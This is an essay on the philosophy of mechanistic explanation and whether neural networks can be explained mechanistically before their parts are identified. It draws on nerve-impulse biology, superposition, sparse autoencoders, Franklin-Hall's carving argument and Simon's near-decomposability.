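# Mechanistic explanation when the units to be explained are not yet identified

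## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what the parts of a neural network might be

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing the system's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the result. For example, biologists explain how the heart pumps blood by describing its chambers and valves and the timing of their movements. Philosophers of science have written about this kind of explanation at length since the 1990s, mostly using examples from biology and neuroscience in which researchers eventually agreed on what the parts were.

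Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have borrowed this idea to try to work out how trained artificial neural networks, the systems behind current language and image models, produce their outputs. They have not agreed on what a network's parts are. Some have argued for single neurons, others for patterns across many neurons or portions of the network's numerical settings. It is also often unclear how best to describe the behaviour that needs explaining. This raises the question of whether anyone can explain a system mechanistically before settling what its parts are.

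### The elements of a mechanism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely accepted minimal definition. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for that phenomenon. A phenomenon is a stable, repeatable occurrence or capacity that calls for explanation. It differs from the data that are evidence for it. For example, a voltage trace from one experiment is evidence for the phenomenon of nerve cells firing.

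Earlier definitions were stricter. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) required a mechanism to produce "regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". The minimal version drops regularity, so a mechanism may work only once. Some other accounts also require that one could change each part without disturbing the rest. The minimal version does not, which matters for neural networks because their parts may overlap. *Thinking About Mechanisms* also gives activities as much weight as things. An explanation that lists the parts but doesn't say what leads from one stage to the next is incomplete.

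The nerve impulse, or action potential, has all of these elements. The phenomenon is a brief change in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is 60 to 70 millivolts below the outside. When the cell fires, the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and then drops below its resting level, and the cell is briefly harder to excite. The parts include sodium ions, which carry a positive charge, and sodium channels, which are proteins that span the membrane.

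Machamer and colleagues follow the rise in voltage step by step. A voltage change spreading along the cell repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the channel protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. The protein bends as a result, and hairpin-shaped stretches of it move into the pore, where their pattern of charges makes the opening selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow into the cell and make its inside positive.

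The activities are repelling, turning, opening and flowing. The organisation is partly spatial, since sodium channels are especially dense where the cell body meets the axon, the long fibre that carries the impulse. It is also temporal, since the shape of the impulse depends on when the channels open and for how long. The same cell contains DNA and a nuclear membrane, but Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, leaves both out of the mechanism because they are irrelevant to the impulse and its shape. So something can be inside the system without being part of the mechanism. Here, a unit is a proposed part, and a component is a unit that researchers have shown to contribute to the phenomenon.

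### Causal history, inner workings and redescription

We can explain why a balloon expands by saying that someone heated it, or by saying that its gas molecules are moving faster and striking the rubber harder. Philosophers call the first explanation etiological, because it gives a causal history, and the second constitutive, because it describes inner workings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction for mental capacities. An etiological explanation might cite brain development and interactions with parents to explain how a person comes to have a capacity, while a constitutive one might describe how people encode memories of episodes in their lives.

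Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, argue that a causal history and an account of how a mechanism works each have a different explanandum (the thing to be explained). A causal history of protein synthesis explains why there is a protein at the end, while an account of the cell's components at work explains the process of making it.

Some apparent explanations only repeat the phenomenon in other words. The stock example is saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has hallucinogenic power. Scientific laws can have the same fault. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, consider the rule that, in the last phase of respiration, cells make at most three molecules of the energy carrier ATP for each molecule of oxygen they use. The rule summarizes many cases without explaining any of them. The limit is three because the reaction that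 forms most of the ATP happens three times in the sequence of steps that ends by forming water.

A redescription can be much more sophisticated than that. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre, from which they could derive the threshold, form and speed of the impulse. For the current that sodium carries, they wrote

I_Na = G_Na · m³h · (V − V_Na)

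Here G_Na is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium, V is the voltage, and V_Na is the voltage at which sodium has no net flow. The variables m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. For instance, when m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, the sodium conductance is 7.5 per cent of its maximum. Hodgkin and Huxley built m and h to fit their measurements, and described the equations as only "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability".

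Craver agrees with them that the equations describe how the conductance changes but not why. He argues that the difference matters in practice because someone who knows the mechanism can say what would happen under many more kinds of interference, including conditions in which the equations would fail. He grants that the equations were partly explanatory when combined with what physiologists already knew about ions and membranes.

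### Sketches, placeholder words and wrong guesses

In 1952, physiologists had a mechanism sketch, an incomplete description with gaps that nobody could yet fill. A mechanism schema also omits detail, but the detail is available. "DNA makes RNA makes protein" is a schema because a biologist can expand each step into known molecules and reactions. In practice, the line between sketches and schemas is not sharp.

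A gap in an explanation is harder to see when a word covers it than when a diagram marks it with a question mark or an empty box. Craver's examples of such placeholder words include "activate", "inhibit", "process", "encode" and "represent", the last two of which are common in research on neural networks. Each can name a job without any account of what does it or how. "Channel" was once such a word. Between 1965 and 1973 biophysicists argued about it at their annual meetings, where prominent scientists would ask anyone who used it to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Craver thinks placeholders are harmless while everyone remembers what they are, but that people who forget have only an illusion of understanding.

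Filling the gaps with a plausible story is not enough either. Hodgkin and Huxley had a picture in mind when they wrote m³h. Three "activation" particles must each reach the right place in the membrane, each with probability m, and a fourth particle, which can block the flow, must be out of the way, which has probability h. Multiplying these probabilities gives the formula. This is a how-possibly account, which describes parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. Hodgkin and Huxley said that the success of the equations was no evidence for it, because quite different equations would have fitted equally well. A how-actually account describes the parts that do produce the phenomenon, and for the nerve impulse it came only with the study of real channels.

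One clear and workable how-possibly account of protein synthesis turned out to be wrong. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, fit into differently shaped holes along the DNA helix. James Watson proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The order of the bases would determine the order of the holes, and so the order of the amino acids. But most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, the sites of protein synthesis, and biochemists found that this RNA has much the same base sequence across species whose DNA differs greatly. Such similar holes were unlikely to produce such different proteins. Machamer and colleagues conclude that a mechanism can make a phenomenon intelligible without being the mechanism that actually produces it.

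Craver offers some criteria for telling real parts from convenient fictions. A real part has a stable cluster of properties, and several independent methods can detect it. Researchers can use it to change other things. It is relevant to the phenomenon being explained, and it exists under the relevant conditions, not only in contrived laboratory set-ups. Sodium channels meet all these criteria. Biochemists have isolated and sequenced them, physiologists have recorded from single ones, and drugs that block them stop the nerve impulse. Craver admits that there is no clear threshold of evidence at which a posited part counts as real.

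### What a trained network consists of

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer contains neurons, which have little in common with nerve cells. In a simple network, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. It passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative, and this output is called its activation. If two earlier neurons give 3 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the constant is zero, the activation is 0.5. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Language models also have attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

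Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons and the kinds of operation, but a training procedure sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them over a vast number of examples so that the outputs improve. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The training history explains etiologically why the network has a capacity, but not how that capacity works.

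Hodgkin and Huxley had no means of looking at an ion channel, whereas anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and record every activation. Researchers lack a decomposition, meaning a division of the network into units, that makes these numbers understandable. Engineers set the boundaries between neurons and layers before training began, and the learned mechanisms may not follow them.

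### Neurons and directions as units

The single neuron is the obvious candidate. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, draws on thousands of hours spent studying neurons, many of them in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some neurons worked well as units. One family detects curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at a different orientation, and the researchers could imitate these neurons by setting weights by hand. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, and the researchers found no subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. They make connections hard to interpret because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight covers 25 possible relations.

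Larger built-in parts of a network are also unsuitable as units. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that attention heads are polysemantic as well, and that whole layers are too coarse.

A second candidate is the direction, a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Olah and colleagues proposed that the basic units of networks, which they called features, correspond to directions, with the single neuron as a special case. The word "feature" can mean the unit inside the network or the property of the input that the unit responds to, such as the presence of a curve. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

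Directions matter because a network can have more useful directions than neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colours. If two dimensions hold red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), a third colour has to share the same two numbers.

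Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a violin. A cat produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a violin (0.6, 0.8), and each pair is that property's direction. A property's score is found by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the property's direction and adding the results, so the violin score is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. A property counts as present if its score is above 0.9.

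| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Violin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Violin | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

When the picture contains only one of the three, the scores are correct. A researcher who watched only neuron 1 would see it respond to cats and violins, and one who watched only neuron 2 would see it respond to cars and violins. The two things in each pair are unrelated. Each neuron responds to both because three things are packed into two numbers, and the pairing disappears when the researcher measures along the three directions instead.

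In the last row of the table, a cat and a car together produce a violin score of 1.4, which is a false alarm. If each property appears independently in one picture in a hundred, the pair appears in about one in ten thousand, so the network may do better with this rare mistake than with no way to represent violins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that this arrangement works when few features are active on any one input and the network can tolerate some interference.

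Small networks learn such arrangements. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes networks trained on artificial data whose features the designers knew in advance. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, the networks stored extra ones in superposition. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is true of large networks or a useful way of thinking about them.

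### Dictionary features, circuits and pieces of the weights

If superposition holds in a large network, researchers don't start with a list of directions like the one given in the example above. They try to learn the list with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The entries in this dictionary are called dictionary features, and they have become the most popular candidate units in the field. They differ from other directions in how they were chosen, since a training procedure selected them for being able to rebuild the activations from a few entries at a time.

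A circuit is a set of connected units that is said to carry out a particular task. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced curve detectors back to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid. The strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so each stretch of curve the early detector finds excites the later one. This comes close to what philosophers mean by a mechanism, with parts, activities and organisation. A circuit can also be part of something larger. But describing a circuit depends on a prior choice of units, so a circuit drawn between neurons and one drawn between dictionary features are different proposals about the same network.

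All the candidates so far divide up activations, or start from such a division. Sharkey and colleagues point out that activations are what a network's mechanisms work on, while the weights, together with operations such as replacing negative totals with zero, implement the mechanisms. In the nerve cell example, a researcher who catalogues activations is like one who has studied the currents but not yet described the channels. This is the argument for using pieces of the weights as units. The full set of weights can be written as a sum of several sets, each used on only some inputs, so a piece need not be a block of neighbouring weights. A single weight of 0.7, for example, might be the sum of 0.5 from one piece and 0.2 from another.

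### Relevant to what?

For Bechtel and Abrahamsen, the component parts of a mechanism are those that help produce the phenomenon of interest. Kaiser and Krickel conclude that nobody can identify the components without knowing what the phenomenon is. Hodgkin and Huxley did not know about channels, but they did know the phenomenon. They had a list of eight characteristics of the nerve impulse, with measurements, that any proposed mechanism had to reproduce.

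Researchers do not always have a stable explanandum of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that investigators often revise their description of the phenomenon as they learn about the mechanism. With neural networks, it can be hard to distinguish such a revision from a change of units. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general text usually have no good entry for refusing harmful requests, whereas dictionaries trained on chat do. Perhaps the general text contained too little refusal for the autoencoder to pick it up. But they also consider that such a search may fail because the network does not divide things up as the researchers' concept does, in which case "refusal" could be several phenomena under one name. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would want to know which units are components, but a unit counts as a component only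 if it is relevant to the phenomenon, which is itself in doubt.

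## Arguments over whether the parts must be identified first

The refusal example is circular, since researchers seem unable to identify either the phenomenon or the components without first identifying the other. A critic could conclude that the mechanistic account does not apply to this kind of research at all, because there is not yet a definite mechanism for an explanation to describe. This is a stronger complaint than saying that an explanation has gaps.

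### Glennan's law and the argument from it

Philosophers of mechanism generally agree that every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kauffman with first stating the idea, in the 1970s, but some philosophers call it Glennan's law, after Stuart Glennan. Which parts an explanation includes depends on the phenomenon. For example, the heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. An explanation of the sound would include the chest wall, because it carries the sound to a listener's ear, but the chest wall has no role in the pumping.

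The law has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, there is no mechanism without a phenomenon. On the strong reading, stating the phenomenon precisely is also enough to settle which parts belong to the mechanism, even if nobody yet knows what those parts are.

The critic's argument needs only the weak reading:

1. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, so where nobody has fixed a phenomenon there is no particular mechanism to describe.
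2. A part belongs to a mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon.
3. A mechanistic explanation describes the components, what they do and how they are organised.
4. In some research, including much research on neural networks, nobody has fixed either the phenomenon or the units.
5. So this research has no determinate mechanism to describe, and the mechanistic account does not apply to it.

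Mechanists accept the first three premises, or something close to them. Kaiser reports in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that there is general agreement that a mechanism consists of all and only the components relevant to its phenomenon. The fourth premise is true to different degrees in different projects. Researchers who study refusal can describe their phenomenon roughly, since anyone can watch a model decline a request, but they may not be able to specify it exactly.

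The step to the conclusion is less secure because "fixed" changes its meaning. In the fourth premise it describes what researchers have decided or found out, but the conclusion is about what exists. A network's parts may be definite while researchers are still arguing about them, just as a burglary has a culprit before detectives have a suspect. The comparison works less well for the phenomenon, because researchers partly choose what to explain, and until they choose, they have no particular set of parts to look for.

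### A standard for finished explanations

One reply is that the mechanistic account sets a standard for finished explanations and doesn't require any particular knowledge at the start. Similarly, medical researchers can agree on what would count as a cure for a disease before they know which drug might work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one such standard, which Craver and Kaplan call "Salmon completeness" after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A complete description would cover all the parts, properties, activities and organisation relevant to the phenomenon, and nothing else. Existing explanations all fall short of this standard, and scientists don't have to meet it, or even know how far they are from it, to explain a phenomenon.

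In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein distinguishes a mechanism in the world, a model that represents it, and an explanation, which is someone's answer to a question about why something happens. This distinction helps show the critic's mistake, which is to draw a conclusion about the mechanism from defects in the models.

This reply does not help researchers judge the partial results they have now, and nearly all results in interpretability are partial. The standard of "all the relevant parts" also picks out one list only if there is one right way to divide the system. If a neuron-by-neuron description and a direction-by-direction description of a network both left nothing out, the standard could not be used to choose between them.

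### What a sketch can explain

A second reply is that explanation comes in degrees, so researchers can partly explain a system before they have settled what its parts are. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver argue that a model begins to explain once it conveys some information about what happens inside the system, even if that information is incomplete. A model that gives only the system's inputs, its outputs and whatever modifies the relation between them is not a constitutive explanation.

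What counts as explanatory also depends on the question. Siegel and Craver point out that the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why a heated balloon popped. If someone asks instead why gases expand when heated, the same law only restates the phenomenon.

Some information about a system's insides does not depend on the choice of units. If someone shows that a language model works out a sentence's language before its topic, that finding holds whether the units turn out to be neurons, directions or pieces of the weights. Other claims depend more on that choice. In the earlier example with two neurons and three objects, someone who never showed the network a violin might conclude that neuron 1 detects cats, when it also responds to violins.

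So a researcher can sketch a mechanism before identifying its units, but it is harder to see how they could do so without at least a rough idea of the phenomenon. Siegel and Craver's threshold requires information about the mechanism that underlies a particular phenomenon, and a true statement about the inside of a network does not meet it until the researcher has that rough idea.

### Correcting the phenomenon and the parts together

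Researchers may be able to start with a guess at both and use each to correct the other. Kaiser describes the relation between them as reciprocal.

A problem can be soluble even when its unknowns depend on each other. Suppose that each of two numbers must be 1 more than half the other. We can't calculate either without the other, but we can guess that the first is 0, which makes the second 1. The first then becomes 1.5 and the second 1.75, and further corrections bring both closer to 2, the only value that satisfies both rules. Successive correction leads to one answer only when the constraints are strong enough. If the rules required only that the two numbers be equal, a guess of 7 for both would satisfy them, and so would any other matching pair.

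The best-known account of how scientists identify a system's parts is Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity*, first published in 1993. Drawing on the history of cell biology, cognitive neuroscience and genetics, they describe two heuristics. Decomposition is the attempt to distinguish the system's functions and its structures. Localisation assigns a particular function to a particular structure. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel treats a model as mechanistic when it identifies components in this way and gives each a task.

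The heart illustrates the procedure. An investigator starts with a provisional phenomenon, the heart's rhythmic contraction, and a guess about what it does. William Harvey guessed that the heart works like a pump. The investigator also has to decide which system is responsible. A heart can keep beating for a while outside the body, which suggests that the rhythm originates in the heart itself.

Localisation comes next. If the heart is a pump, something must push the blood out and something must stop it from flowing back. The investigator assigns the first job to the ventricles and the second to the valves, then decomposes further, taking the contraction of a ventricle as a new phenomenon and looking for its parts. These include muscle cells, which contract, and the disks that join them. Finally, the investigator must put the parts back together and show that, arranged as they are, they would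 pump blood.

Each step rests on an assumption that may be false, and each kind of failure calls for a different response:

- If the description of the phenomenon is wrong, the investigator changes it. Bechtel and Richardson call this reconstituting the phenomenon, and there are well-documented cases in biology and psychology.
- If the investigator has picked the wrong system, the boundary has to move. A behaviour that seemed to come from inside an organism may depend on something in its surroundings.
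- If no single structure performs the function, the investigator can divide the function into simpler ones and look for a structure for each, or allow that the component is spread out. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats localisation as a heuristic that researchers sometimes have to abandon, and not as part of what a mechanism is.
- If the parts behave quite differently once separated, studying them one at a time will not reveal how the whole works, and the investigator has to study how they are connected.

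Researchers start with these assumptions because they greatly reduce the work when they hold. In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who can test only whole combinations will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts.

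Even a mistaken localisation can be useful. Wimsatt (2006) argues that identifying something with a structure, or locating it in one, is a powerful way to generate new predictions. For example, if the valves stop blood from flowing back, a damaged valve should leak. If it doesn't, the investigator learns that the guess was wrong and has some idea of which guess to change.

This is the best reply to the critic, because it describes what scientists do when neither the phenomenon nor the parts are settled. It also uses the premises about relevance throughout the research, since each provisional phenomenon determines which provisional parts are worth testing. But it does not guarantee a unique result. Bechtel and Richardson found that different choices during research lead to different explanatory models, so two groups studying the same system could arrive at different phenomena and different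 sets of parts, with each group's parts fitting its phenomenon well.

Others doubt that an account this flexible is still an account of mechanisms. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that localisation and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither. Mechanists must then either broaden their account or admit that it has counterexamples. In later work that Hochstein discusses, Silberstein adds that broadening the account could make it trivial.

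The objection is more serious for decomposition than for localisation. The minimal definition of a mechanism requires organised parts but does not require each part to be in one place, so a direction spread over a thousand neurons is an acceptable candidate for a part. It is much harder to see how a mechanism could have no parts at all. In Hochstein's borderline example, a liquid's flow depends on its molecules, but we could swap them around without changing the flow, whereas a nerve cell would stop working if we swapped its ion channels with its neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between cells.

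### Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons

All three replies assume that research could at least end with the right parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not explained what makes parts the right ones. Her example is a capacity of the nerve cell that biologists understand well. The cell releases neurotransmitters at its far end when, and only when, neurotransmitters reach the branches where it receives signals.

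In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitters bind to channels in the cell's membrane and set off a nerve impulse, which travels along the cell. Calcium then enters at the far end, and small sacs there release their neurotransmitters.

Franklin-Hall then cuts the same cell into four large chunks, each about a quarter of its length. The arriving neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on to the fourth, which releases neurotransmitters. The model describes organised parts that affect one another, and every statement in it is true, but it seems worthless as an explanation. Franklin-Hall calls the fault a carving error. Anyone can invent such divisions for any system, so a great many models meet the mechanists' conditions, but only a handful seem to explain anything.

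She argues that Craver's criteria for real parts do not exclude the quarter-neurons. Instruments can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron as well as those of a channel. An electron micrograph records how dense the material is at each point, and the scientist divides the picture into parts. Altering one quarter alters the next, and the quarters exist in normal cells. Their relevant properties are also stable, because each quarter can do its share as long as the whole cell can pass on a signal.

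If mechanists demanded the most stable parts available, only the particles of basic physics would qualify. But biologists still use proteins in explanations, even though proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall also argues that quarter-neurons pass mutual manipulability, Craver's test of whether changing the part can change the whole and vice versa.

A simpler answer is to accept whatever divisions competent scientists use. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as any group that taxonomists recognise as one, which doesn't explain what a species is. The answer can't be used in interpretability, because competent scientists there disagree about which divisions to use.

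Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanists' account is incomplete, not that it is wrong. Her example still weakens the strong reading of Glennan's law more than any gap in present knowledge could, because the phenomenon is precise and the science is mature, yet together they do not select one division into parts. The same problem arises for a language model with forty layers. Someone could divide it into four blocks of ten and truthfully report that each block changes the input to the next.

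Mechanists could reply that the quarter-neuron model explains something, but very little. It passes Siegel and Craver's low threshold because it includes the information that the signal reaches the second quarter before the third. But unlike a model that includes sodium channels, it can't be used to predict what a drug that blocks those channels will do. On this view, we should prefer the division that lets us answer more questions about what would happen if we interfered with the system.

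A description of every atom in a system would answer more questions than a description of the mechanism's immediate components. Many mechanists nevertheless want to stop at those components, one level below the phenomenon, and explain the components' own parts separately. Franklin-Hall replies that they need to justify stopping there. If taking a system apart once makes the explanation better, taking it apart again should improve it further. Also, nobody can identify the immediate components without first knowing which parts are components.

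### Strong and weak interactions

An older idea, from Simon's essay first published in 1962, is to divide a system where interactions are weak. He calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently over short periods and responds to the others only in an aggregate way over long periods.

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, a few hours later the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, although the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building will be at one temperature.

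The table below is a smaller version of Simon's, with four cubicles. Each number is the strength of the connection between two cubicles, meaning how readily heat flows between them.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 100 | – | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 | – | 100 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 100 | – |

The connection strengths add up to 204, counting each pair once. If we put P and Q in one part and R and S in the other, the connections we cut add up to 4, or 2 per cent of the total. If we put P with R and Q with S instead, we cut 202, or 99 per cent. We can therefore work out the parts from the connection strengths without seeing the boundaries between them.

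The division also makes the system easier to describe. Suppose the cubicles are the same size and heat flows in proportion to the difference in temperature. The gap between P and Q then shrinks at a rate of 202, which is 2 × 100 from the heat they exchange directly and 2 from their contact with the other room. The gap between the average temperatures of the two rooms shrinks at a rate of only 4. If P starts at 28 degrees, Q at 20, R at 18 and S at 14, both gaps start at 8 degrees. By the time P and Q are within a tenth of a degree of each other, the rooms' averages are still more than 7 degrees apart, and from then on one thermometer in each room is enough to describe the system.

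The next table has the same total, spread evenly.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Q | 34 | – | 34 | 34 |
| R | 34 | 34 | – | 34 |
| S | 34 | 34 | 34 | – |

There are three ways to sort four cubicles into two pairs. Each way cuts connections worth 136, or 67 per cent of the total, and every temperature gap shrinks at the same rate, so no pair reaches a common temperature before the rest. The four cubicles still exist, but there is no reason to prefer one way of grouping them into larger parts. Simon thinks systems like this are much rarer in nature than nearly decomposable ones, because complex things evolve faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. This argument may not apply to neural networks, because training adjusts all of a network's weights together and does not assemble finished pieces.

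Near-decomposability deals with part of Franklin-Hall's problem. It gives a reason, other than scientific custom, to reject the pairing of P with R. It also does not depend on specifying a phenomenon, so researchers can use it to propose units before they have settled what to explain, which gives them a place to start in the circle. They still have to find out separately which of those units matter to any particular phenomenon.

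The idea less clearly excludes quarter-neurons. A nerve cell is long and thin, so relatively little crosses any one cut through it. In a row of nine cubicles with a strength of 10 between neighbours, the total is 80, and any single cut removes 10. A low score is therefore not enough to show that a boundary is real. Moving the boundary in the building from the wall between the rooms to a partition makes the score much worse, whereas moving it in the row of nine makes no difference, which is at least a sign that the row's division is arbitrary.

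Kaiser also doubts the criterion because strengths of different kinds are hard to compare and someone has to choose how weak is weak enough. She adds that it fails to exclude background conditions and side effects that do not contribute to the phenomenon. She thinks it works better for identifying objects, such as populations and ecosystems, than for identifying the components of a mechanism. A muscle fibre, for example, has a membrane around it, but the mechanism of muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside that membrane. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity for these pathways, but denies that this is a reason against studying their parts separately.

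A more basic problem with neural networks is choosing the rows of the table. Simon could start from cubicles, but someone who measures interactions in a network has already decided what is interacting. Suppose two neurons have activations x and y, which become 0.5x + 0.4y and 0.4x + 0.5y at the next step. Each neuron depends on the other almost as much as on itself, so they look inseparable. If we instead take their sum and difference as the units, the new sum is 0.9 times the old sum and the new difference is 0.1 times the old difference, so neither unit affects the other.

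A system can have many interactions when described in one set of units and none when described in another. If the system computes only weighted sums, a change of units will nearly always remove the interactions, so finding units that don't interact proves little. Real networks also contain steps that act on each neuron separately, such as replacing negative totals with zero, and these make non-interacting units harder to find.

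### Interests, facts and perspectives

Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, doubt that anyone can identify parts without first assigning a function. They argue that one could divide a grandfather clock into left and right halves, metal and wooden pieces, or large and small pieces just as well as into gears, chains, weights and springs, even though the latter seem to be parts even to someone who has no idea what a clock is for. Someone who wants a doorstop will care about different properties from someone who wants to know the time.

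Interaction strengths are more useful for identifying parts than this argument implies. A gear holds together when it turns and pushes on its neighbours only at the teeth. This is a reason to count the gear, but not the left half of the clock, as a part, though only if we are interested in movement. If we measured heat flow instead, a gear and its metal axle might count as one part. Dewhurst and Isaac are right that identifying parts involves some judgement of relevance, but that judgement may be no more specific than choosing which kind of interaction to measure.

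Their main target is local hierarchy realism, their name for a version of the strong reading of Glennan's law. It holds that once we have specified a phenomenon, there is a fact about how its mechanism divides into components, how those divide into subcomponents, and which things belong on which level. Mechanists commonly add that causes act only between things on the same level, since a whole consists of its parts and so does not act on them.

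Dewhurst and Isaac's counterexample is the firing of a nerve cell during neural computation. Usually, one cell makes another fire by releasing neurotransmitters across the gap between them, so both cells are on the same level. But a group of cells also produces an electromagnetic field, which can influence when a single cell fires (ephaptic coupling). The field is on a higher level than the cells that generate it, and since it acts on the receiving cell, that cell must be on the higher level too. If the sending cell is one of the group, it is on the same level as the receiving cell in the neurotransmitter analysis but on a lower level in the field analysis.

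Dewhurst and Isaac acknowledge that the example depends on how much ephaptic coupling contributes to normal brain function, which neuroscientists still dispute. If it matters only in disease, it belongs to a different phenomenon and there is no conflict. They cite a 2019 study in which Chiang and colleagues cut through tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and found that slow waves of activity still spread across the cut, where neurotransmitters could not have carried them. Researchers connect waves of this type with storing memories.

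Even if it contributes a great deal, the example does not make the parts uncertain. Anyone would list the two cells, the neurotransmitters and the field. The two analyses differ in how they divide these parts into levels, and the conflict arises only if causes must stay within a level. So the example counts against a unique hierarchy but leaves open whether there is a unique set of components. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons are a stronger challenge to the idea of a unique set.

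Kaiser describes a realist response to the dependence on scientists' interests. Scientists choose which phenomenon to study, and they may choose for practical reasons or change their minds. But once they have specified it well enough, the facts determine what is relevant to it. She attributes this position to Glennan and thinks Craver is also committed to it. Bechtel disagrees, holding that scientists impose boundaries on mechanisms to suit their explanatory purposes.

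The realist's answer is enough to defeat the critic's conclusion. Suppose researchers have not decided whether "refusal" means declining to give dangerous instructions or producing an apology of a certain form. Each is precise enough to study, and some things in the network are relevant to it whether or not anyone has found them. The researchers have several definite mechanisms to choose from and have not said which one they mean. They have good reason to state the phenomenon more exactly, but their indecision doesn't show that the mechanistic account fails to apply.

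But the answer determines only what is relevant, and a system may have more than one set of relevant parts. Wimsatt argued in the 1970s that different theoretical perspectives divide some complex systems into different parts whose boundaries do not coincide, and he still called himself a realist. His position is a form of perspectival realism, the view that claims about parts can be true of the world while depending on a perspective, such as a set of concepts and purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that most recent work on mechanisms assumes some version of this view.

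Perspectival realism fits cases in which two divisions match on what affects what. Dewhurst and Isaac show that their two hierarchies match in this way, because a chain of causes and part-whole relations in one can stand in for a direct cause in the other. But the quarter-neuron model also matches the textbook on what affects what, in what it covers, so a perspectival realist cannot call it false and has to explain why it is a worse perspective.

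## Cases from biology, psychology and neuroscience

The claim that scientists can correct their account of a phenomenon and their list of its parts together is partly historical, so we can compare it with past research. Geneticists changed what they were trying to explain, psychologists divided memory into several kinds, and neuroscientists went from studying single neurons to studying large groups of them. All of them made progress before they had settled on what they were explaining. Philosophers disagree about what justified the changes.

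### Data and phenomena

In a 1988 article, James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished phenomena from the data that are evidence for them. Woodward (1989), in *Data and Phenomena*, points out that very different devices can detect the same phenomenon. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN found evidence of weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between subatomic particles, in photographs of tracks through a heated liquid. Physicists at an American laboratory found evidence of them in patterns of electrical discharge. The photographs and the discharges have little in common, and each depends on quirks of the equipment.

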